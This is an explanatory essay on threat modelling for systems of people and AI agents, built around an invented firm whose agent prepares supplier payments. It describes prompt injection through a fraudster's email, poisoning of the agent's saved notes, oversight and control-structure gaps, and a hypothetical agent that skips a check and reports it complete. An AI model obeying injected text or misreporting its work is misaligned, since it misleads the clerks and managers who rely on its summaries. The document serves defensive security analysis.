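# Threat modelling for systems in which people and AI agents may err, be deceived or act against the system

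## People and AI agents as parts of a system

A threat model states what a system must protect, what could cause harm and by which routes, and what its writers assume about each part of the system. In the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, fifteen practitioners define threat modelling as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about security and privacy. A representation is usually a diagram, and the analysis covers only what the diagram shows. If the diagram includes a mail server and a bank interface but leaves out the person who approves payments, the analysis will miss the threats that involve that person.

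Four questions organise much of this work. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, dates their development to 2006–2014 and defends their exact wording. The first, "What are we working on?", sets the scope. Shostack prefers it to "What are we building?", which in his experience leads a team to reopen everything it has already built, when changes cost most. A manager or new employee can answer the second, "What can go wrong?", without security jargon. The third is "What are we going to do about it?", and a team may respond by reducing a risk, removing it, accepting it or transferring it to someone else. For the last question, Shostack asks whether the team did a good job, while his colleagues on the Threat Modeling Manifesto ask whether it did a good *enough* job. Their version suits a team that is just starting, but Shostack thinks it weakens attention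 to the long term because it is hard to tell what "good enough" would be.

The running example is an invented firm, with illustrative figures, that pays 1,000 supplier invoices a month. An AI agent (a system built on a language model that chooses and carries out actions through tools such as email, a browser or a payment interface) reads the suppliers' emails and prepares payments and changes of bank details. A clerk approves them from a summary that the agent writes, and a manager countersigns large sums. The firm must protect its money and its record of suppliers' bank details, because one false entry in that record misdirects every later payment to that supplier. Every payment passes through the agent and the clerk, so the threat model needs some account of how those two behave, as well as the server failures and stolen passwords that can affect any system.

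### Roles and departures from them

A component is any part of the system whose behaviour the threat model must describe. The payment database, the clerk, the manager and the agent are all components. Each component has a role specification, which sets out what it should do in each situation the designers foresee. The clerk's specification might be to approve a payment if the summary shows the same account number on the invoice and in the supplier's record, to approve a change of bank details if the summary reports a request from the supplier, and to hold everything else.

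A deviation is any departure of a component from its role specification, whatever the cause. The idea comes from research on security protocols, which are fixed exchanges of messages that let, for instance, a bank's server establish that it is dealing with a particular customer. *Modeling Human Errors in Security Protocols* (Basin, Radomirović and Schmid, 2016) counts every departure of a person from the role specification as a human error and deliberately disregards the person's intention and reasons. A customer who types a password into the wrong device has erred in this sense whether she was careless, ignorant or under someone's influence. The broader word "deviation" is more convenient for this concept because "error" usually suggests an honest mistake. The concept also applies unchanged to AI agents. An agent deviates when it prepares a payment that its role specification rules out,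 regardless of what happened inside it.

The extension is weaker than the original because a protocol specifies each step exactly, whereas a job description or a firm's standing instructions for its agent leave many situations open. People may then disagree about whether a deviation took place. Adhikari, Bayley and colleagues (2009) raise a similar objection to the vocabulary of human error in *Human Reliability Analysis*. They argue that an action can seem reasonable to one person and an unreasonable failure to another, and that hindsight makes sound decisions look like mistakes. They prefer to speak of behaviour, without blame. A role specification written in advance answers part of their objection, because it sets the standard before anything goes wrong.

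Deviation and harm can also occur separately. A clerk who telephones a supplier about an odd request, although no procedure calls for it, departs from the role and may save the firm money. A clerk who approves a fraudulent change of bank details because the summary shows a request from the supplier has done what the role requires. The fault lies in the design, which gives the clerk only the summary to go on. Such faults can be common. In a survey of 61 failures in drinking-water distribution, Adhikari and colleagues counted 172 separate error conditions, of which 65 (38%) were human errors and 62 (36%) were latent design errors. These proportions may not hold for accounts payable, but a threat model that listed only deviations would have missed over a third of the error conditions in those cases.

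### Error, influence and own aim

The remedy for a deviation depends heavily on its cause, although the size of the loss does not. A threat model needs to distinguish only three causes: the person or agent made a mistake, was deceived, or acted against the system.

*Error* is an unintended mistake. The clerk might misread two different account numbers as the same and approve the payment, or the agent might copy the total from the wrong line of an invoice.

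*Influence* is manipulation by someone else. For example, a fraudster emails the agent in a supplier's name, claims that the supplier has changed banks and gives a new account number. The agent accepts the email as genuine and prepares the change. Manipulating a person into an action that serves the manipulator is usually called social engineering. Basin and colleagues observe that attackers often choose this route because it is easier than attacking machines or breaking encryption. They add that people are bad at recognising fraudulent websites, even in laboratory studies where they have been told to look for them.

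In prompt injection, someone places text in what an AI agent reads so that the agent acts on it as an instruction. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes it as a form of social engineering specific to conversational AI. A fraudster's email might contain only a false statement about a bank account, which could deceive a clerk just as well as an agent. It might also include a sentence telling the agent to record the new account details as already verified. Both are attempts to influence the agent, but only the added sentence is prompt injection in the strict sense, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would miss the false statement.

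*Own aim* is a goal that conflicts with the role. The clerk might secretly own one of the suppliers and approve its inflated invoices. An agent told to clear the queue by the end of the month might skip a check and report it as complete. For an agent, the term means behaviour that consistently serves an outcome other than the one in its role specification, and it does not imply malice or consciousness. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) includes AI agents that act against the systems they operate in among the risks that organisations need to plan for. The experts consulted for the paper ranked threat modelling of such attacks among the ten most cost-effective priorities in AI security. The ranking reflects their judgement and does not measure how often agents behave this way. Several of the paper's authors also work for companies that sell AI security services,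 as the paper discloses.

A clearer display of account numbers will help a clerk who misreads them, but it will not stop a clerk from defrauding the organisation through a supplier he owns, and it may even make the fraud easier. Causes also combine; for example, a tired reader is more likely to believe a forged email. Payment records may show that a deviation occurred without showing why.

### How a decision-maker differs from a valve

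A clerk or an AI agent responds to what an input means. The same account number may look routine in one email and suspicious in another because of the words around it. The role also leaves room for judgement about what counts as a request from the supplier and what counts as an odd one. Other people can influence this interpretation and judgement with a plausible story, a deadline or someone else's name. A valve cannot be persuaded in this way, and engineers can work out how often valves stick by testing a thousand of them.

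In *Towards Modeling Cybersecurity Behavior of Humans in Organizations*, Kürtz (2026) brings together the factors that psychologists and security managers use to explain employees' security behaviour. Some exist long before an attack, such as motivation, knowledge of threats, formal role and the culture of the organisation, while others arise at the time, such as fatigue, divided attention and time pressure. In his account, behaviour follows from how employees assess the situation and how much freedom they believe they have to act. A clerk who suspects an email is fraudulent may still approve the payment if she thinks she lacks the authority to hold it.

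Kürtz then transfers several of these factors to AI agents. The employee's role corresponds to the agent's system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Organisational culture might correspond to the training that shapes a model's general conduct. Just as some employees evade inconvenient security controls, he suggests, an agent may favour a malicious source that is easy for a machine to read over a legitimate one that requires a login. Kürtz offers these correspondences as a starting point for research and does not test them. They are useful for generating questions about an agent, but they do not justify assuming that whatever works on staff, such as an awareness course, has an equivalent that works on software.

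### How an AI agent reads and acts

At the centre of an AI agent is a language model, a program that takes a sequence of text and produces a continuation of it. A second, quite ordinary program surrounds the model and turns its output into actions. In the invoice firm, the work proceeds in rounds:

1. The surrounding program assembles a text from the system prompt, the current task, a list of the available tools and everything the agent has read so far.
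2. The model continues that text, either with a final answer or with a request to use a tool, for example to open the next email.
3. The program carries out the request and adds the result, in this case the entire email, to the text.
4. The next round begins with the longer text.

Within a few rounds the agent has opened the email, looked up the supplier, drafted the payment and written the summary for the clerk. By then the firm's instructions and the supplier's words are part of a single stream of text, and the model uses all of it to choose the next action. Developers do mark the source of each passage, and OpenAI's listed defences include training models to tell trusted instructions from untrusted ones. But training only gives the model a learned tendency to make this distinction, much like a clerk's sense of whom to obey, and that tendency can fail. A correctly written conventional payment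 program treats the contents of an email as data and never as a command, whereas the model in this kind of agent has no such barrier between the two.

According to Kürtz, an agent that reads a web page containing hidden instructions while researching a question may ignore them or act on them, depending on the model and on how convincing the wording is. OpenAI warns users against broad instructions such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because the wide latitude makes it easier for hidden content to mislead the agent. The invoice agent's job is uncomfortably close to that example.

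### Two older ways of describing the people in a system

Engineers have had to describe human behaviour in systems before, and two of their traditions settled on nearly opposite simplifications.

Safety engineers developed human reliability analysis (HRA), a family of methods for finding and estimating human errors in a technical system. It began in the 1960s with risk assessments for the United States nuclear energy programme. According to Adhikari and colleagues, the early methods treated an operator much like a microchip or a load-bearing beam. The analyst drew a tree of the possible steps from an event such as an alarm to success or failure, and attached a probability to each human failure. A failure to respond was called an error of omission, and an unintended action was called an error of commission. For the invoice firm, the analyst would give the clerk a fixed probability of approving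 a wrong payment and combine it with the probability that a wrong payment reaches her.

A constant failure rate is useful for comparing designs, but it leaves out most of what distinguishes a person from a physical component, including stress, motivation, training and the influence of colleagues. Checks by different people also interact. Adhikari and colleagues mention cases in which each member of a team wrongly assumed that another had done the checking, and some evidence that people take less care when the equipment around them has more safeguards. Later methods allow for stress, organisational culture and people's ability to recover from their own slips, although Adhikari and colleagues judged that, by 2009, none had combined everything known about individuals, teams and organisations. A constant failure rate also does not account for an opponent, which matters where money is at stake,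 so it describes a clerk who misreads numbers by accident far better than one who chooses which numbers to misread.

Security researchers started with assumptions about the opponent. Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, assumed a saboteur who can obtain any message on the network, is a legitimate user and can start a conversation with anyone. They assumed that everyone else follows the protocol. In one of their examples, a sender encrypts a secret so that only the receiver can read it and attaches her name. The protocol requires the receiver to decrypt the secret, encrypt it again for the named sender and return it as confirmation. The saboteur intercepts the message, replaces the sender's name with his own and passes it on. The receiver follows the protocol without error and returns the secret in a form that the saboteur can read.

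Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* compares a network under an adversary's control to a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. It contrasts this with Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong in the ordinary way. But the paper also reports that ordinary mistakes gave attackers most of their opportunities in surveys of banking systems and utility meters. The great majority of actual security failures there came from people exploiting blunders in design and management, and direct attacks on the encryption were rare.

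The protocol tradition leaves out the honest participant who makes a mistake or is persuaded to do something wrong. In Dolev and Yao's model, the saboteur may be an insider, but each participant either follows the protocol exactly or is free to do anything. Basin and colleagues note that researchers generally model people as infallible, and they call this assumption unrealistic. They examined a protocol in which a customer sends a transaction to a bank and a trusted device then displays the transaction for her to confirm. Using verification software, they proved that if the customer is infallible, the bank accepts only transactions she really sent. When they modelled a customer who may do anything, the most fallible of the several kinds of human they define, they found an attack in which the adversary submits his own transaction, the device displays it correctly, and the customer presses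 OK without reading it. The clerk in the invoice firm is in much the same position as that customer, except that her display shows a summary written by an agent that the adversary may already have deceived.

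## Drawing who decides, who informs them and what they may do

An analysis can reach only the people and channels in its diagram, so threat modelling starts with an inventory. For a system of people and AI agents, it has four steps:

1. List every decision-maker, meaning every person or agent whose choice can change what the system does. This includes those who act rarely, such as whoever writes the agent's instructions.
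2. List every channel through which information or pressure reaches each of them, including telephone calls and remarks across a desk.
3. List every action each of them can take. Doing nothing counts, because a clerk who leaves a payment in the queue has delayed it.
4. List every party that can overrule each of them, and note whether it can do so before the action takes effect or only afterwards.

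The inventory also needs to list what could be lost. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) derive losses from what each person affected by a system values. Their example is an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The user values privacy, so leaking private details is a loss, as is notifying the other people at a meeting late, because they value timely news. The invoice firm's suppliers value prompt payment, so late payment joins theft on its list, and a safeguard that holds every odd invoice for a week can itself cause a loss.

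### The invoice firm in full

In the invented firm, suppliers write to a shared mailbox, and purchasing staff forward invoices to it. The agent reads the mailbox, the record of suppliers' bank details and the notes it saved in earlier months. An administrator writes its system prompt and chooses its tools. The manager works from the same summary as the clerk, with the clerk's approval attached.

| Decision-maker | What reaches it | What it can do | Who can overrule it | Who can influence it |
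|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Emails in the shared mailbox; the supplier record; its own notes; the system prompt | Draft payments and changes of bank details; write summaries; save notes | The clerk, before anything takes effect; the administrator, by switching it off | Anyone who can get an email into the mailbox; the administrator |
| Clerk | The agent's summaries; the manager's instructions; telephone calls | Approve or hold; telephone a supplier | The manager, for large sums only | The agent, through its wording; the manager; a caller posing as a supplier |
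| Manager | The same summaries, with the clerk's approval | Countersign or refuse large payments; set the clerk's deadlines | No one, before the payment leaves | The agent; the clerk; anyone who can make a payment look urgent |
| Administrator | Requests from the manager; fault reports | Change the agent's instructions and tools; switch it off | The manager | The manager; the agent's vendor; someone posing as either |

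The table shows a weakness. The manager never sees a change of bank details, because it involves no sum of money. When a large invoice arrives the following month, its account number matches the falsified record, so the manager sees nothing wrong and countersigns a payment to the fraudster.

### Data-flow diagrams and trust boundaries

Most security teams would turn this table into a data-flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* sets out the usual symbols: a circle for a process, two parallel lines for a data store, a one-way arrow for data in motion and a rectangle for an outside party. For threat modelling, it adds the trust boundary, a line marking where authority or trustworthiness changes in the system.

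In a data-flow diagram of the invoice firm, the supplier is a rectangle, the mailbox and the supplier record are data stores, and the agent is a process between them. A trust boundary separates the supplier from the mailbox. Data-flow diagrams are good at showing how an outsider's data can end up in a place the firm trusts. A fraudster's account number, for example, crosses the boundary in an email, passes through the agent and is stored in a record that the firm treats as its own. Anyone who later consults the record sees the number but no sign that an outsider supplied it.

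*Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020) identifies four shortcomings in how data flow diagrams represent security concepts, data, levels of abstraction and deployment. The paper also distinguishes three meanings of "trust boundary", according to the Shostack + Friends blog, so two people in the same meeting may interpret an unlabelled dashed line differently. The blog's objection to the paper's question of whether such diagrams are "enough" is that no single standard of enough suits everyone.

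For a system with human approvers, the most troublesome convention in data-flow diagrams is treating users as external entities. Teaching notes from the University of Minnesota describe external entities as things the designer does not get to design, and usually include a system's users among them. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* likewise gives users as an example of an entity outside the designer's direct control. This is right for the supplier but describes the clerk poorly, since the firm decides what her screen shows, how many payments she handles and when she may refuse one.

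### Putting the overseer inside the diagram

*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) breaks with this convention. It models human oversight, in which people watch an AI system and step in to reduce its risks, as if it were an IT application. It draws the overseer as a process inside the system because she plays an active part in it. The AI system and the software that supports the overseer are also processes, drawn with double circles to show that a real installation would break them down further.

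Three external entities interact with these processes: the users (people or other IT systems), a superior such as the organisation's management, and an external advisory board that sets the goals of oversight. Most of the arrows start or end at the overseer. Users send her reports, and the AI system sends her operating data, which her support software turns into advice. She sends the AI system interventions, such as a corrected parameter or an order to shut down. She also reports to the superior, who sends her instructions, and the advisory board sends guidelines.

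Five privilege boundaries cross these arrows. Two separate users from the AI system and from the overseer, and three separate the overseer from the AI system, the superior and the advisory board. A privilege boundary ordinarily marks a change in the right to write data or run software, but Ditz and colleagues extend it to the right to intervene. Under this definition, the overseer ranks above the AI system because she can stop it, and management ranks above her because it can instruct her. This lets a data-flow diagram show some of the authority in an organisation.

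The study also lists the points where someone could get in or data could get out. The three entry points are the users' login, the overseer's login and the access that superiors have. The three exit points are the AI system's output, the response to the overseer's login and the reports to superiors. These lists change in a real installation. In the study's example of an eye clinic, where an AI system helps interpret retinal scans, the patient in front of the scanner becomes an entry point. The doctors appear twice in the diagram because they both use the system and oversee it. They can also talk to the patient, which gives them information that doesn't pass through the AI system.

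Ditz and colleagues then list the assets that need protection. Two are physical (the overseer's credentials and the users' data) and seven are abstract. Three of the abstract assets are the familiar computer security properties of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The other four are conditions for effective oversight, which Ditz and colleagues take from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues.

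*Epistemic access* means the overseer knows enough about the AI system, and about the consequences of stepping in, to notice trouble and respond sensibly. The clerk has little of it if she sees only a summary.

*Causal power* is the ability to change what the AI system does. The clerk can withhold approval, but she cannot correct the agent's notes or recall a payment that has left the bank.

*Self-control* means that the overseer governs her own actions. Fatigue and intoxication weaken it. Threats also weaken it, because they let someone else control what she does.

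An overseer has *fitting intentions* if she wants to carry out her duties for the right reasons. The most extreme failure is to hire a malicious overseer, but poor working conditions can also reduce an honest overseer's motivation and attention.

Listing these conditions as assets means that an attacker who exhausts or misinforms the clerk has damaged something the firm set out to protect, even if he never touches a computer. The study's list of threats includes such attacks as well as technical ones.

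The diagram is deliberately abstract. Ditz and colleagues reached it by reasoning about a generic case, and they describe their lists of assets as incomplete. It also fits the invoice firm badly in one respect. The diagram shows the AI system and the overseer's support software as separate processes, whereas the firm's agent both prepares the payment and writes the summary the clerk uses to judge it. Combining these jobs adds no boundary crossing, so an analyst who examined only the boundaries would not notice it, even though it largely determines whether the clerk can catch the agent's mistakes.

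### Control structures

Safety engineers use a diagram called a control structure, which makes this dependence easier to see. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards that arise from how components interact, including when no single component has failed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) begins the analysis of a system's behaviour with its control structure, in which authority runs from top to bottom. A controller sends control actions down to the process it controls, and feedback travels up. The controller chooses its actions according to its own picture of the process, which may be wrong. A flight crew that believes the aircraft is descending when it is climbing can execute a dangerous command perfectly.

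The same component can be both a controller and a controlled process. In the invoice firm's diagram, the manager is above the clerk, the clerk is above the agent, and the agent is above the payment interface and the supplier record. Leveson and Thomas treat assigning priorities as a form of control, so the manager's instruction to "clear the queue by Friday" belongs on the diagram as a downward arrow. An arrow shows only that a controller can send a command, not that the recipient will obey it.

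To find out what feedback a controller needs, the analyst works backwards from its responsibilities. Leveson and Thomas illustrate this with the unit that controls an aircraft's brakes:

- The unit must pulse the brakes during a skid.
- To do so, it must know that the aircraft is skidding.
- Sensors must therefore report the speed of the wheels.

The clerk must not approve a change of bank details unless the supplier asked for it, so she needs to know whether the supplier did. Her only feedback on that point is the agent's summary. She is therefore supervising the agent by relying on its own account of what it did, and she cannot correct this by being more careful.

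The method also requires the analyst to decide what counts as control. A pilot who declares an emergency triggers a response from air traffic control but has no authority over it. Similarly, a supplier's email may set the agent to work, but the supplier has no authority over the agent. The email therefore belongs among the other inputs, which are neither control actions nor feedback. In a prompt injection, an outside input of this kind has the effect of a control action.

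Some flaws are visible as soon as the diagram is drawn, such as two controllers that can give conflicting commands to the same component, or a control action with no assigned controller. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the control structure of a generic AI company from public documents, using a method related to STPA and designed for early concepts. Four control actions had no named controller, including the authority to pause, restrict or reroute. They caution that companies may have assigned these duties internally without saying so publicly. The invoice firm has the same gap, because the administrator can switch the agent off but nobody is responsible for deciding when he should.

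Drawing a control structure takes judgement. Carlucci and colleagues expect different analysts to draw different structures from the same sources, and they value the methods for leaving those judgements open to inspection. Leveson and Thomas worry little about mistakes over who controls whom, because analysts will still examine a command in a later step even if it is mislabelled as feedback. Their reasoning does not cover an arrow missing from the diagram. A control structure also shows little about where data came from. For example, an arrow labelled "details of proposed change" looks the same whether the supplier or a fraudster wrote the details.

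### Security ceremonies

Neither drawing can show much of what the clerk does when she picks up the telephone. To cover such steps, the security researcher Carl Ellison introduced the ceremony, which extends a security protocol to everything it leaves outside the network, including what people read, type, carry and say to each other. *Layered Analysis of Security Ceremonies* describes layers that run from the computer network to society as a whole, and notes that attackers may target users differently according to the users' beliefs and cultural values.

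Prisacariu (2014), in *Actor Network Procedures as Psi-calculi for Security Ceremonies*, works through a bank login that Pavlovic and Meadows had drawn as a ceremony. The customer, her computer, her bank card, the card reader and the bank's computer are separate nodes. The bank sends a fresh number to her computer, which displays it. She types the number and her password into the card reader. If the password matches, the card releases a long secret, and the reader combines it with the fresh number to produce a response. She copies the response from the reader's display into her computer, which sends it to the bank.

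An ordinary protocol diagram might show this as two messages between two computers. The ceremony also shows the customer carrying a number from one device to another, and each time she could misread it or type it into the wrong device. Because she and her computer are separate nodes, the drawing can represent a computer that displays one thing and sends another.

Suppose the invoice firm tells the clerk to confirm every change of bank details by telephone. A data-flow diagram would gain an arrow between the clerk and the supplier, and a control structure would gain a source of feedback. Both would look sound even if she took the number from the email that requested the change, in which case the fraudster would answer and confirm his own request. Whoever writes the ceremony would have to record which number she dials and where she found it.

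*Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (Swambo, 2022) applies ceremony analysis to a system for safeguarding bitcoin, and its tables suggest a way to record such details. The tables list the source of each item of data that devices receive, the procedures in which it arrives and is confirmed, and the trusted parties involved in confirming it. For a new account number in the invoice firm, the source would be an email, the number would arrive when the agent reads the mailbox, and the entries for the confirmation procedure and trusted parties would be blank.

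Prisacariu expects ceremonies to grow large because they spell out so many assumptions. A firm would probably not want one for every routine invoice, but a change of bank details justifies the effort. Some researchers also verify ceremonies formally, as in *User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (2025), which includes both people and technical systems in its set of agents.

### What drawings commonly leave out

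When a diagram leaves out a person, it often shows an action that nobody performs. If an arrow labelled "approved payment" leaves a payment system but nobody in the diagram approves payments, the clerk is missing. Sometimes she appears only as a rectangle at the edge, with the power to release money but no role specification. The administrator is even easier to forget because he takes no part in handling individual invoices.

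Organisation charts and workflow diagrams record formal approvals, so they tend to omit pressure from managers. If a diagram shows an approver sending reports upwards and receiving nothing in return, it has probably left this pressure out. Ditz and colleagues draw arrows in both directions. The downward arrow matters even for small payments that the manager never countersigns, because a clerk whose manager sets her deadlines and writes her appraisal will feel pressured by a message that says "pay this today", whether it comes from him or from someone impersonating him. The firm must therefore ask who else could exploit his influence over her.

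The drawing usually has one arrow into a shared inbox where it needs several. A single arrow labelled "Supplier emails" leaves out the messages the firm's inbox receives from strangers and the invoices that purchasing staff forward. Forwarded invoices are awkward because an outsider wrote them but they arrive under a colleague's name. Listing everyone who can put text into the inbox, and drawing an arrow for each group, makes these differences visible.

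Stored memory is harder to notice because it looks like part of the agent. Doshi and colleagues point out that what an agent's tools return can sway all its later reasoning within a task. Saved notes can carry that influence into later tasks. Suppose an agent reads a fraudulent email in March and notes that the supplier's new account is verified. In June it mistakenly relies on the note. Nothing in June's mailbox is false, so a reader couldn't trace the mistake on a drawing that omits the memory. Microsoft's definition of a data store includes both temporary and permanent storage, so the notes should have their own symbol, with arrows for reading and writing and a record of whose words can end up there.

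An approver who depends entirely on the agent for information is easy to miss in a busy diagram, but erasing the agent shows what still reaches the approver. In the invoice firm, the clerk would still have the manager's instructions and any incoming telephone calls, but neither tells her whether a supplier asked for a change. She needs at least one source of information that bypasses the agent, such as a screen that shows the original email beside the existing record. An arrow for this source shows only that the information is available to her, and she may not check it. Doshi and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation grow used to them, and 1,000 invoices a month is about 50 every working day.

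## Choosing how far each person and agent might deviate

For every decision-maker in the drawing, the analyst has to decide how far that person or agent might depart from the role specification. For example, a clerk who is given a second screen with the original email might not read it. The analyst's assumption matters because a payment procedure that is safe when the clerk never errs can be worthless if she does whatever a caller tells her.

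The usual assumptions form a rough scale:

- A component that *never errs* follows its role specification exactly.
- A component that *makes a limited number of slips* knows its task but goes wrong in a fixed number of places. The clerk might forget to compare the account numbers on one invoice.
- A component that *keeps a few fixed rules* may do anything that those rules allow. The clerk might approve payments at random but never tell anyone her password.
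- A component that *does anything it is told* has no rules at all. The clerk approves a payment because an email tells her to.
- A component that *deviates when it pays* follows its role until it would gain by departing from it.
- A *Byzantine* component may do anything for any reason. It may lie differently to different parties and work with other Byzantine components.

These steps do not form a strict ranking. Basin and colleagues compare assumptions by the behaviour they permit. One assumption is more cautious than another if it permits everything the other does and more, so slips and fixed rules cannot be ranked against each other. A clerk who is allowed one slip might type her password into the wrong window. A clerk with a fixed rule about passwords never does that, but might approve every invoice in the queue. The position of a component that deviates when it benefits from doing so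 depends on how much it stands to gain. The most cautious assumptions differ less, since a person who obeys a fraudster's every instruction can do almost as much damage as the fraudster's accomplice.

### Adding slips or removing freedom

Modellers can represent a fallible person in two ways. The skilled approach starts with someone who never errs and adds particular mistakes, such as skipping a verification step through inattention. The rule-based approach starts with an untrained person who may do anything and adds rules that limit their behaviour. Basin and colleagues adapted both from a psychological account of human error, which distinguishes familiar routines from general rules of the form "in this situation, do that". They assume that people never misapply a rule, although the psychological account includes such mistakes.

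They develop only the rule-based approach, which suits members of the public. A bank cannot expect every customer to know each step of its login procedure, but it can ask them all to keep their passwords secret.

The untrained person in their model is little more than a store of information with labels such as "password" or "transaction". Anyone, including the adversary, can add to the store or ask for what is in it. The person can invent new values, send anything he knows to anyone and accept anything he receives, but he needs a computer to encrypt a message. No protocol can keep a secret that such a person knows, because the adversary can ask him for it. Each analysis covers the security of one person, surrounded by any number of untrained people whom the adversary may also exploit.

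Basin and colleagues define four guidelines for making this person safer. Each applies to a chosen kind of information:

- Never tell it to anyone. This suits a private key.
- Tell it only to one named recipient, over a channel that others cannot read. This suits a password, which would be useless if its owner could never enter it.
- Never accept it from anyone. A person who refuses all links to software updates, and relies on the updater built into the program, avoids malware that poses as an update.
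- Whenever it arrives, compare it with the version you already have. This suits the details of a bank transfer.

All four guidelines apply at every moment, so people can remember them without knowing the protocol. The analysis software models a guideline by ignoring every sequence of events in which the person breaks it.

### A login that depends on one rule

The main worked example is MP-Auth, a protocol for logging in from a computer that an adversary may control. The customer also carries a personal device, such as a telephone, which Basin and colleagues assume to be free of malware. The device already holds the bank's public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only the bank can read. A login proceeds as follows:

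1. The customer types the bank's name into the computer, which contacts the bank's server.
2. The server generates a random number and sends it, with its own identity, through the computer to the device.
3. The device displays the server's identity. If it is the right bank, the customer types her user name and password into the device.
4. The device generates a second random number and encrypts it with the bank's public key. It combines the two numbers into a new key, encrypts the user name and password with that, and sends everything through the computer to the server.
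5. The server replies with evidence that it could read the second number, and the device displays "success".

The computer carries the password only in encrypted form. Basin and colleagues tested the design with Tamarin, a program that tries to prove a security property for every possible run of a protocol and otherwise looks for an attack. They asked it to prove that whenever the server accepts a login in the customer's name, she has done something since the server began that login.

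Tamarin proved this for a customer who never errs. For an untrained customer, it found an attack in which she types her password into the computer before the server has started. The adversary can then produce the messages the server expects and log in while the customer and her device do nothing. The proof succeeds again if she follows one rule, to type the password only into the device, so this is the rule the bank most needs its customers to remember.

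### Why an OK button defeats the guidelines

MP-Auth can also confirm transactions after login. It has the weakness described earlier, in which an adversary submits his own transfer and the customer presses OK on her device without reading the display. Basin and colleagues prove that no combination of their four guidelines fixes it.

The guideline about comparing details doesn't prevent the attack, because it applies only to information that the customer takes in. A customer who ignores the display has taken in nothing, so she can press OK without breaking the rule. The guideline about refusing information also fails. A rule against ever sending "OK" would stop the attack along with every legitimate transfer, and a rule that she may send "OK" only to her device permits what she does in the attack. She needs to know that she must not press OK unless the device has just shown her own transfer.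 That rule concerns one particular step, and the four guidelines cannot express it.

A verification code forces the customer to read the device's display before she can continue. The device shows a fresh, unpredictable code beside the details of the transfer, and she has to type the code instead of pressing OK. An untrained customer can still copy the code and ignore the amount, and Tamarin finds that attack. But if a customer follows the guideline about comparing details, the protocol is secure, because she can no longer get the code without also receiving the details she is supposed to compare.

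The clerk in the invoice firm would gain less from such a code. Basin and colleagues assume that the customer already has a correct record of what she wants, perhaps on paper, whereas the clerk's only record of a supplier's new account number is the agent's summary. A code would make her look at the summary more often, but she would still have nothing to compare it with.

### Six telephone-based protocols

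Basin and colleagues then compared MP-Auth with five other protocols in which a telephone helps a customer log in. When a protocol had no method for confirming a transaction, they added the transaction to its messages. The adversary controls the computer in every case.

| Protocol | What the telephone does | Login, customer does anything she is told | Transaction, customer does anything she is told | Transaction, customer compares the details |
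|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cronto | Scans an encrypted image and displays a one-time password | Secure | Fails | Secure |
| Google 2-Step | Receives a code, which she enters along with her password | Secure | Fails | Secure |
| One-time password by text message | Receives the only password she needs | Secure | Fails | Secure |
| MP-Auth with OK button | Encrypts her password | Fails | Fails | Fails |
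| MP-Auth with verification code | Encrypts her password and displays a code | Fails | Fails | Secure |
| Phoolproof | Signs a challenge from the server | Proves only that her telephone took part | Secure | Secure |
| Sound-Proof | Compares background noise with the computer's recording | Proves only that her telephone took part | Fails | Fails |

The first three protocols protect an untrained customer's login because she has to read something from her phone and type it into the computer each time. Phoolproof protects her transactions because she enters them on the phone, which signs them before they reach the untrustworthy computer. An earlier comparison of login schemes rated Cronto and Phoolproof equal in every security category, and the two look different only when the analysis allows for human error.

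In this table, a "secure" login means only that the customer took part, and a "secure" transaction means only that she sent it. She still takes part if a fraudster telephones and persuades her to read out a code, and she still sends the transaction if he persuades her to enter his account number in Phoolproof. In both cases she loses her money, even though the design is secure in this sense. A firm that borrows one of these designs therefore needs to state the property it wants. The invoice firm wants to be sure that the supplier requested a change of bank details, and proof that the clerk approved the change would not establish that.

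### Altering a person's steps one at a time

The rule-based approach does little to model the ordinary mistakes of trained people. Sempreboni and Viganò, in *X-Men*, come closer to the skilled approach. They use a program to alter the correct sequence of steps through what they call mutations, in which the person skips an action, replaces one message with another or adds an action. The program can also combine mutations.

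If the program alters only the person's steps, the rest of the modelled system often stops responding, because it was designed for the original steps. Real systems often do respond, because their developers noticed what users were doing and added a way to handle it. The program therefore also alters the other participants so that they can continue after the mistake. It passes each altered version to Tamarin, which looks for violations of the security goals. The analyst then has to check whether any attack Tamarin finds also works on the real system, since the alterations may have made the attack possible.

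One of Sempreboni and Viganò's examples is the Oyster card, which passengers on the London Underground touch on a reader at the start and end of a journey. They reconstructed the procedure from their own experience as passengers. Even without an adversary in their model, they found three ways for passengers to lose money. A passenger who forgets to touch in leaves an incomplete journey, for which the maximum fare was between £8.00 and £19.80. A passenger who touches in with a bank card and out with an Oyster card creates two incomplete journeys. A passenger with two valid cards in their wallet may pay with both. Transport for London already warned passengers about such mistakes, so the contribution is finding them automatically from a description of the correct procedure.

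The second example, Google's single sign-on, did include an adversary. Google had shortened a signed message to save time, which let a dishonest service reuse the message to impersonate a customer. The program reproduced this flaw with a mutation that replaced the full message with part of it, and so found the known attack.

*User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (2025) adds a fourth alteration, performing steps in the wrong order, and applies the method to an AI receptionist planned for the headquarters of Poste Italiane in Rome. A visitor shows the receptionist a booking code, clicks an emailed link to confirm his identity and receives a second code that opens the turnstile. In one attack, he clicks a link from another booking, and the receptionist may admit him if the booking system does not check that the link matches the booking. In another, he scans the booking code again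 instead of clicking the link, and the system accepts the scan and continues out of order. A visitor with two booking codes can also start two parallel procedures and authenticate himself twice.

The receptionist includes a chatbot built on a language model, but the analysis assumes that it works normally. The study lists four combinations, according to whether the visitor errs and whether the machine malfunctions, and examines only the one in which the visitor errs and the machine works normally. A firm with an AI agent would also need to examine the two in which the machine malfunctions.

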